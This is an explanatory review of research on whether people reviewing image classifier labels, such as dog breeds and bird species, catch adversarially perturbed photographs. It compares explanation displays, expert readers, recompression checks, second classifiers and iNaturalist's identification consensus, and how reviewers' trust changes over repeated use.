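| Display | Dogs, natural errors rejected | Dogs, perturbed errors rejected | ImageNet, natural errors rejected | ImageNet, perturbed errors rejected |
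|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone | 42% | 68% | 61% | 71% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 39% | 65% | 59% | 70% |
| EP heatmap | 32% | 59% | 60% | 75% |
| Prominent-object heatmap | 46% | 67% | 60% | 72% |
| Similar photographs | 33% | 58% | 63% | 75% |

Nguyen and colleagues write that adding an explanation tended to make people agree with the wrong label on perturbed dogs. The table supports this for EP heatmaps and similar photographs, which each lowered accuracy by about ten points. The drops for the other two heatmaps are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers' significance test on all the dog photographs together also found significant drops only for EP heatmaps and similar photographs.

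Similar photographs also led people to accept more of the correct labels, 80% compared with 75%. We can measure how well people told right labels from wrong ones with d′, counting acceptance of a correct label as a hit and acceptance of a wrong one as a false alarm. For perturbed dogs, d′ was about 1.2 with confidence alone and 1.0 with similar photographs. For natural errors, it was 0.5 and 0.4. Similar photographs made people slightly worse at telling right labels from wrong ones, but mainly made them accept labels more often.

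Accepting labels more often improves a reviewer's accuracy when most labels are right. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted their results to match an ordinary mix of unaltered dog photographs, people shown similar photographs judged 82.9% of labels correctly. A rule of accepting any label with at least 50% confidence was right 81.1% of the time, and people shown the other displays did worse than the rule. An explanation that improves a reviewer's everyday accuracy can therefore let more attacks through.

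### Why were perturbed errors easier to reject than natural ones?

With only the classifier's confidence score to help them, people rejected 68% of the wrong labels on perturbed dog images and 42% of those on unaltered ones. Lower confidence scores on the perturbed images probably don't explain the difference. Of the wrong labels on unaltered images, a third had a confidence below 30%, a third between 40% and 60%, and a third of at least 80%, and the researchers say they divided the perturbed images the same way.

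The naturally misclassified photographs may differ from the perturbed ones in more than the perturbation. The network perhaps misclassified them because the dog is an untypical example of its breed, and sometimes the error is in the dataset's label. The perturbed photographs came from the general pool, most of which the network labelled correctly before the attack, so they probably show more typical dogs.

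The wrong labels on the perturbed images may also have been less similar to the true labels than those on the natural errors. Nguyen and colleagues left out natural errors in which the network took a dog for something else, because people could reject those at once. They don't describe a similar filter for the perturbed images. Their examples of perturbed dogs have labels close to the true breed, such as a collie labelled as a Shetland sheepdog, but an untargeted attack can produce any of the network's 1,000 labels.

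The check questions are another possible cause. Five of the ten showed dogs with plainly wrong labels produced by the same kind of attack. The researchers discarded anyone who got fewer than eight right, which removed the people who were worst at rejecting wrong labels on perturbed dogs. Everyone who remained had rejected at least three of those five labels. The ImageNet experiment apparently used ordinary mistakes for its checks, and the gap between perturbed and natural errors there was only 10 points, compared with 27 for dogs.

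Finally, people may have seen the noise, since the budget of 16/255 was twice the largest in the bird survey. Nguyen and colleagues assumed the remaining artefacts were too small to sway anyone, but they didn't test this. Every perturbed photograph in the experiment also had a wrong label, so a participant who distrusted any grainy picture would have scored well without knowing anything about dogs. To rule this out, researchers would have to include photographs with equally strong noise and a correct label.

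Real reviewers would probably reject fewer of these labels. Two thirds of the labels in the test were wrong, which probably made participants more willing to reject them. The five practice questions, which came with the correct answers, may have had the same effect. But the instructions introduced the classifier as a robot called Sam with whom participants would "team up", which may have made some of them more inclined to agree with it.

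Rejecting the label also doesn't undo the attack. A participant who answered no had said only that the dog wasn't a Shetland sheepdog. In a species survey, unless the reviewer could name the animal, the record would still lack the correct identification that the classifier would have supplied without the perturbation.

### The confidence score and the reviewer's knowledge

People were much more likely to accept a natural error when the classifier was confident. The table shows the share of wrong dog labels they rejected.

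| Classifier's confidence in the wrong label | Confidence alone | Similar photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 67% | 56% |
| 40% to 60% | 33% | 25% |
| 80% or more | 26% | 19% |

Part of this trend may come from the photographs, since confident mistakes probably involve closer look-alikes and more errors in the dataset. Every group saw the score, so the experiment can't show how people would have judged the same pictures without it. But if the score persuades people, an attacker has a reason to keep perturbing an image after the label has changed, until the classifier is confident in the wrong label. The paper doesn't break down the perturbed results by confidence, so we don't know whether this would work. Saving the image as a JPEG may also lower the confidence.

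Participants also said beforehand whether they knew the category. With confidence alone, they judged 61.9% of the labels correctly for breeds they said they knew and 61.6% for breeds they didn't, so having heard of a breed apparently didn't help them recognise it.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with 11 machine learning researchers. On perturbed images, the five who used GradCAM heatmaps rejected 32 of 46 wrong labels (70%), and the six who used similar photographs rejected 47 of 64 (73%). These rates were almost the same as those of the lay participants. The researchers knew how the explanations worked, but they had no special knowledge of the things in the pictures and none of them judged the dog set, so the experiment doesn't show how well a dog breeder would do.

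### Why similar photographs mislead people about look-alikes

A person who can't see any difference between two breeds will accept the wrong name as often as the right one. The participants came fairly close to this on unaltered dogs, accepting 75% of the correct labels and 58% of the wrong ones when the label came with only the classifier's confidence. An attacker only has to make the classifier output a breed that a reviewer can't rule out.

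Showing reviewers similar photographs helps only if they can see how those photographs differ from the one they are judging. On ImageNet, reviewers often could. When a perturbed photograph of a bee eater got the label "lorikeet", the explanation showed lorikeets, whose blue and orange pattern a bee eater lacks, and people rejected the label. But when a perturbed collie got the label "Shetland sheepdog", the explanation showed three dogs that looked much like the collie. People took the resemblance as support for the label, although you'd expect a resemblance whether the label was right or wrong.

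The design of the explanation adds to the problem because the three photographs always come from the category the classifier predicted, so they can't show the reviewer a better candidate. Other designs search all the training photographs. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes a classifier that labelled a Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler, although the three most similar training photographs all showed Tennessee warblers. A reviewer who compared those photographs with reference pictures could have spotted the contradiction. Searching all the training photographs might work less well under attack, because a perturbation that changes the label may also change which photographs count as similar.

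Heatmaps fail for a different reason. Nguyen and colleagues found that they usually marked the dog's face or much of its body rather than a feature that separates one breed from another. A heatmap on a collie's face looks sensible whichever breed the label names. The prominent-object heatmaps sometimes marked irrelevant areas, and people who saw them rejected more labels of every kind, including correct ones, which may be why these people caught the most natural errors on dogs.

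### Matched patches on bird photographs

An explanation might do better if it showed which parts of two photographs the classifier had compared. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested this on CUB-200-2011 with 355 people, none of whom saw perturbed birds. Their best version works as follows:

1. The classifier finds the 50 training photographs that are most similar to the new one overall.
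2. It divides the new photograph into 49 patches and finds the matching patch in each of the 50.
3. It scores each training photograph by its five most similar pairs of patches, among those that matter most for the comparison.
4. It ranks the 50 photographs again by this score and gives the commonest species among the top 20 as the label.

One group of reviewers saw five of the top photographs with boxes around the matched patches, such as two heads or two wings. A second group saw the same photographs without boxes. A third saw similar photographs, also without boxes, from a classifier that skips the patch comparison, and a fourth saw only a label and confidence from an ordinary ResNet-50. Half of the labels were wrong in each group. Some of the rates below were calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

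| Display | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence alone | 90% | 41% | 1.1 |
| Plain similar photographs | 96% | 33% | 1.4 |
| Photographs chosen by patches, no boxes | 93% | 39% | 1.2 |
| The same photographs with boxes | 86% | 53% | 1.2 |

The plain similar photographs lowered the rejection rate for wrong labels to 33%, the same as in the dog study. The boxes raised it to 53%, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that matched patches were the most useful explanation for birds. But d′ is the same with and without the boxes, so the boxes seem to have made people more sceptical without making them better at telling right labels from wrong ones. The researchers suggest that people may have trusted the labels less because some boxes marked background or uninformative patches.

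Rejecting more labels helps when half of them are wrong, as they were here, but can do harm when most are correct. At 85% accuracy, about the level of the networks in this study, a classifier gives 150 wrong labels in every 1,000. If people rejected wrong and correct labels at the same rates as in the study, a reviewer with boxes would reject 80 of the wrong labels but also 119 of the correct ones. A reviewer with plain similar photographs would reject only 50 wrong labels and 32 correct ones, and would judge more labels correctly overall. The comparison between displays is rough because the four groups saw labels from different classifiers, except for the two that differed only in the boxes.

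Boxes didn't help much with the closest look-alikes. People most often accepted a wrong label when a great grey shrike was labelled as a loggerhead shrike, with or without boxes. California gulls labelled as western gulls were among the most frequent mistakes for every kind of similar photograph. An attacker would have the best chance of fooling a lay reviewer by targeting such pairs. Nobody has tested matched patches with perturbed birds.

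### Other experiments with wrong bird labels

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge explanations for bird labels, and hid the species names so that participants would have to rely on the explanations. The table shows how often people believed the classifier was right for each of four kinds of explanation, with 50 participants per kind. Two of these methods, BagNet and ProtoTree, are classifiers designed to be easy to explain, like ProtoPNet.

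| Explanation | Believed when the classifier was right | Believed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM heatmap | 72% | 67% |
| BagNet heatmap | 76% | 58% |
| ProtoPNet prototypes | 73% | 54% |
| ProtoTree prototypes | 66% | 63% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to see new evidence as support for what one already believes. Every participant saw an explanation, because without one they would have had nothing to judge. The results therefore don't show how much the explanations added to people's belief in the wrong predictions.

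In a harder version of the task, people saw four candidate predictions, each with its own heatmap, and were asked which was correct. With GradCAM heatmaps, they chose correctly 71% of the time when the classifier's top prediction was right, but only 26% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. Reviewers who suspect an attack would need the heatmaps to help when the top prediction is wrong and the correct species is one of the classifier's lower-ranked candidates.

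People reject a wrong label much more often if they have already chosen the right answer. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, had 274 people name the bird in each of 12 photographs with the help of reference pictures. Participants then saw the classifier's suggestion, which was right for seven of the 12, and could change their answer.

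| Display | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong answer to correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone | 89% | 41% |
| Heatmap | 84% | 33% |
| Two similar photographs | 79% | 49% |
| Similar photographs with heatmaps | 73% | 50% |

Similar photographs again made people more likely to follow the classifier, whether it was right or wrong. After seeing the advice, all four groups got between 63% and 67% of their answers right. The figures in the first column count only people who had recognised the bird, so they don't cover reviewers who have no answer of their own, as is usually the case for app users who upload a photograph to find out what it shows.

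### What users of a bird app say they do

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, interviewed 20 regular users of Merlin, a Cornell Lab of Ornithology app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Most trusted the app and said it was right nine or ten times out of ten, but many still checked individual identifications. They considered whether the species was common in the area, and they were more doubtful about small brown birds. Some compared their photograph with the app's reference pictures, looked for a bird they had only heard, or asked more experienced birders. A few ignored any identification they couldn't confirm.

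Some of these checks would work better than others against a perturbed photograph. A list of local birds would expose an attack that made the classifier name a species from another continent, but not one that changed its label from song sparrow to Lincoln's sparrow where both occur. Comparing the photograph with reference pictures is close to what the dog reviewers did, and it has the same weakness when species look alike. Hearing the bird sing would help even if the two species look identical, because the attacker has altered only the photograph.

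Three interviewees who knew little about birds said they couldn't judge how accurate the app was. One said it had been perfect so far, and added, "I don't know enough to know if it would be making mistakes." Such users may keep trusting the app even after it gives many wrong labels.

In the same interviews, according to *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), eight of the 20 users wanted to see how confident the app was, and some said they would trust an identification more if the app showed example photographs resembling their own. In the dog experiment, people accepted wrong labels most often when the confidence was high, and showing similar photographs made them accept more wrong labels at every level of confidence.

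The interviewees were describing their own habits, so they may check less often than they say. All were active users, so the interviews left out people who had given up on the app. The interviewees gave little thought to attacks, and one remarked that very few birders would attempt an adversarial attack because it "doesn't benefit anybody".

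## Do expertise, warnings or tools help reviewers catch perturbed images?

No published study appears to have shown perturbed species photographs to ornithologists, entomologists or taxonomists. The 330 people in the bird survey by Redgrave and Czajka came from an online recruitment site. The nearest evidence on experts comes from radiologists who looked at altered mammograms and election security specialists who looked at altered ballots. Some checks don't require anyone to see the perturbation, but there are few measurements of how well they work on species photographs.

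### What experts can read from an ordinary photograph

A small perturbation normally leaves a bird's markings in place, so a specialist might recognise the bird and reject the wrong label. This only works if the photograph shows enough to identify the species. *Overview of ExpertLifeCLEF 2018* (2025), which describes a contest between plant experts and identification software, notes that photographs often lack enough detail. The flower or fruit may be missing, and even the best experts can disagree. The same problem affects fishes, birds and insects.

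In *Species identification by conservation practitioners using online images*, Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2018) asked people with a UK licence to survey great crested newts to sort online photographs of newts into groups and name the species. All of them identified the native species, but they often disagreed, and some were reluctant to name a species. More experienced surveyors were no more accurate. An attacker who made a classifier swap two species that licensed surveyors already confuse would not need to visibly change the image to mislead them.

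### Radiologists and altered mammograms

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested whether experts can recognize altered images. They used generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, to add cancerous-looking tissue to healthy mammograms and remove it from cancerous ones. The altered scans fooled a diagnostic classifier in 69.1% of the cases it had originally diagnosed correctly.

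Five breast-imaging radiologists then judged 436 scans, about half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. Next they studied 100 examples, each showing a real scan, its altered copy and the difference between the two, before judging 440 new scans. The table shows the results before and after this training, with d′ calculated from the published rates. "Unsure" answers, at most 6% of any reader's total, count as wrong.

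| Years in breast imaging | Altered scans caught | Real scans not accepted as real | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29%, then 30% | 6%, then 15% | 1.0, then 0.5 |
| 13 | 51%, then 65% | 35%, then 51% | 0.4, then 0.4 |
| 12 | 35%, then 51% | Under 1%, then 3% | 2.2, then 1.9 |
| 7 | 71%, then 70% | 6%, then 5% | 2.1, then 2.2 |
| Under 1 | 44%, then 27% | 39%, then 35% | 0.1, then −0.2 |

Two readers caught more altered scans after the training, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that it showed promise. But those two also doubted more real scans, and nobody's d′ rose by more than about 0.1. The training seems to have made the two readers more willing to flag a scan without making them better at telling altered scans from real ones. It was very basic, since nobody explained the examples, and a guided course might do better.

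Long experience didn't help much either. The reader with 14 years caught the fewest altered scans before the training, while the reader with seven years caught the most and was the fastest, at about 7 seconds per scan. The least experienced reader spent about 19 seconds per scan and did little better than guessing. *When expertise fails* reports a similar pattern among 31 dermatologists, who had to tell one AI-generated picture of vitiligo, a loss of skin pigment, from three real ones. Residents found it more often than senior specialists, though a single picture is weak evidence.

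In both studies the images contained invented tissue or skin, which an expert can check against anatomy. An expert can check AI-generated birds the same way. For example, eBird shows a generated red-winged blackbird that seems to have fewer than the expected 12 tail feathers. A perturbation that changes each pixel value by a few steps doesn't alter the number of tail feathers, so knowing anatomy won't help a reviewer find it.

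Zhou and colleagues expect experts to catch faint noise more easily than inserted tissue, because the classifier's wrong diagnosis won't match what the scan still shows. They didn't test this, since their readers never made a diagnosis. The argument applies to birds only if the expert examines the picture before accepting the label and the picture shows enough to identify the species.

### What a warning costs

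Before they saw any altered scans, the five radiologists judged 100 scans without knowing that all were real. Individual readers doubted between 8% and 47% of them. Once altered scans were mixed in, all five accepted a larger share of the real ones. The reader with seven years' experience doubted 40% of real scans before and 6% after. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the readers had begun to learn what altered scans look like.

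A general warning would put volunteers who check species records in roughly the position of those radiologists at the start. They would be looking for something that is very rare in the collection and that they had probably never seen, and most of what they flagged would be ordinary photographs. We don't know how much a warning would raise their detection rate, because the bird survey had no unwarned group.

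### How much noise election experts let through

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a paper ballot. Six US election security experts looked at printed examples of six attacks at several strengths, and a majority vote set the level of noise that counted as imperceptible. They chose 16/255 for an L∞ budget and 2 for an L2 budget. The L2 budget is about 11/255 per pixel if spread evenly over a bubble image of 40 by 50 grey pixels.

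People in the bird survey flagged over 80% of images at half that L∞ budget, but the two results are hard to compare. The experts looked at small printed bubbles, and printing alters fine noise. They were also voting on a noise limit, so their vote doesn't measure a detection rate or false alarm rate, and a majority could have approved a level of noise that one or two members had noticed.

### Processing the image again

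If a perturbation only works on exact pixel values, a reviewer can check for it by saving a copy of the photograph at a lower JPEG quality, which changes those values slightly, and running the classifier on both files. If the labels differ, the photograph needs a closer look. The label on the recompressed copy may be the correct one.

In the ballot study, the result depended heavily on the classifier. At 16/255, the attack reduced two convolutional networks to 0% accuracy on the digital images. After Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned the images and cleaned them with a denoising network, both classifiers were 100% accurate, so comparing labels before and after would have exposed essentially every attack on them. But a transformer's accuracy rose only from 50% to 54%, so the same comparison would have exposed very few attacks on it.

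On photographs, the check misses perturbations that the attacker has designed or selected to survive the same compression, like those in the dog-breed study. It also raises false alarms. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, compression alone lowered a general classifier's accuracy by 13.8 percentage points, so its labels must have changed on at least that share of the unattacked images. Gentler compression would change fewer labels but leave more of the perturbation in place. Nobody seems to have measured the check's detection and false alarm rates on species photographs.

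### Asking a second model

A reviewer can also run a second classifier and compare the two labels. This should expose a perturbation computed on the first classifier alone, since plain PGD perturbations transfer poorly between networks of different designs. The comparison fails if both classifiers give the same wrong label, which is more likely when they share a design or when the attacker computed the perturbation on several networks at once.

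Classifiers also disagree about unaltered images. If one labels 93.1% of bird photographs correctly and another 87.4%, they must disagree on at least 5.7%. An adversarially trained second classifier would be harder to fool, but the one Nakka and Salzmann tested labeled only 54.9% of unaltered bird photographs correctly. It would disagree with the first classifier on at least 38%, which is too many to investigate.

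A reviewer can also ask a multimodal model whether a picture looks altered. Fazlija and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on their six attacks, three that recolour images and three that use diffusion models. It consistently detected the altered images for only four of the six, although people rated the images from all six as clearly less real than ordinary photographs. Newer models may do better, but a model that misses changes people can see can't replace human review.

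### Going back to the camera's file

A perturbation is easy to find if the original file is available. Subtracting the original from the suspect image leaves only the perturbation, and multiplying the result by 50 or 100 makes even a change of 1/255 visible. The reviewer can also run the classifier on both images and see whether the labels differ.

eBird asks contributors to preserve the metadata that a camera stores with each photograph, such as the date and settings, because it may need this information to verify images in future. Metadata alone is a weak test, since anyone can copy it from the original to an altered file. Comparing the pictures themselves is stronger but has practical problems. eBird allows cropping and moderate adjustments to exposure and colour, so honest uploads often differ from the camera's file too. If the person who uploaded the photograph is the attacker, they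 can say that they have lost the original. The comparison therefore works best when someone else altered the file after the photographer submitted it, for example in an archive. There are no published results on how often any of this catches a perturbed photograph.

### Requiring several identifications

Suppose each reviewer independently accepts 32% of wrong labels, as lay reviewers did for perturbed dogs when they saw only the label and its confidence. Two reviewers would both accept a wrong label 10% of the time, and three would do so 3% of the time. On iNaturalist, however, two matching identifications are enough, and the uploader can supply one. If the uploader accepts the app's wrong suggestion, only one other person has to agree, which would happen 32% of the time.

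The identifications aren't fully independent either. *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* describes users confirming wrong names that the platform's AI had suggested, often European or North American species for animals photographed in Brazil. The people identifying an image also all look at the same, possibly altered, file.

Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues note in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data* that most identifiers are experienced, but that iNaturalist gives experts no extra weight. Under its two-thirds rule, one specialist who disagrees is enough to remove a record's "Research Grade" status if two beginners have agreed on a wrong name, but not if three have.

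Confirmed records are still mostly right. In an experiment by iNaturalist (2024), experienced users judged 97% of Research Grade records to be correct, compared with 79% of those that still needed identification. Research Grade accuracy was 95% in a larger experiment by iNaturalist (2024), with 10,000 records and over 2,750 validators. Callaghan and colleagues cite a more recent experiment that found 1% of these records wrong and another 8% uncertain.

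Easy species probably get confirmed sooner, so the gap between 97% and 79% doesn't measure how many mistakes the extra identifications removed. *Community Science*, a study of small mammals, found negligible error rates for distinctive species but about 20% for northern flying squirrels, which people confuse with southern ones. Attacks are most likely to produce confusion between similar species, but none of these experiments is known to have included perturbed photographs.

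### Trust over repeated use

Reviewers' trust in a classifier also changes with experience. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, reviewed research on reliance on AI and report that a few conspicuous errors often make people hesitate to use a system again. They argue that obvious attacks therefore become less effective, since people who no longer rely on a system can't be misled by its wrong labels. People who have seen a long run of correct answers, however, check less carefully. Fan and colleagues tested their own model of changing trust only in simulations. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (2023), an experiment in which people identified birds, found that attacks reduced their trust in the classifier and their reliance on it, by an amount that depended on when the attacks occurred.

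Losing trust in the classifier can make reviewers less accurate, because the classifier is usually right. Suppose a beginner can name 400 of 1,000 birds unaided, while the classifier names 931 correctly until an attacker makes it misname ten of those. A beginner who always followed the classifier would still get 921 right. One who stopped using it after noticing the attacks would no longer be misled by them, but would get only 400 right, 521 fewer.

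Errors only reduce trust if people notice them. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave more than 200 people AI answers with written explanations, some of which argued persuasively for a wrong answer. Participants trusted the wrong answers almost as much as the correct ones. Their trust fell gradually when they repeatedly detected misleading explanations and recovered after a run of honest ones. Overall trust in AI was about the same after the study as before. People were most easily misled on hard tasks and in subjects that depend on facts. Identifying a sparrow species is arguably both hard and dependent on facts, although the experiment used text, not perturbed images.

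If this carries over to species identification, attacks that change the label to a look-alike species may do little to reduce reviewers' trust in the classifier, and they would become wary mainly after the attacks that are easiest to catch.

There is little research to settle these questions. For a 2025 review, Fan and colleagues took 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025, searched the titles and abstracts for 15 terms related to people, compared the abstracts with descriptions of six topics, and checked the results by hand. Only nine papers dealt meaningfully with human factors, and none fell under decision-making or human oversight. The true number is probably somewhat higher than nine, because the review counts no papers for 2021, the year the dog-breed study came out.
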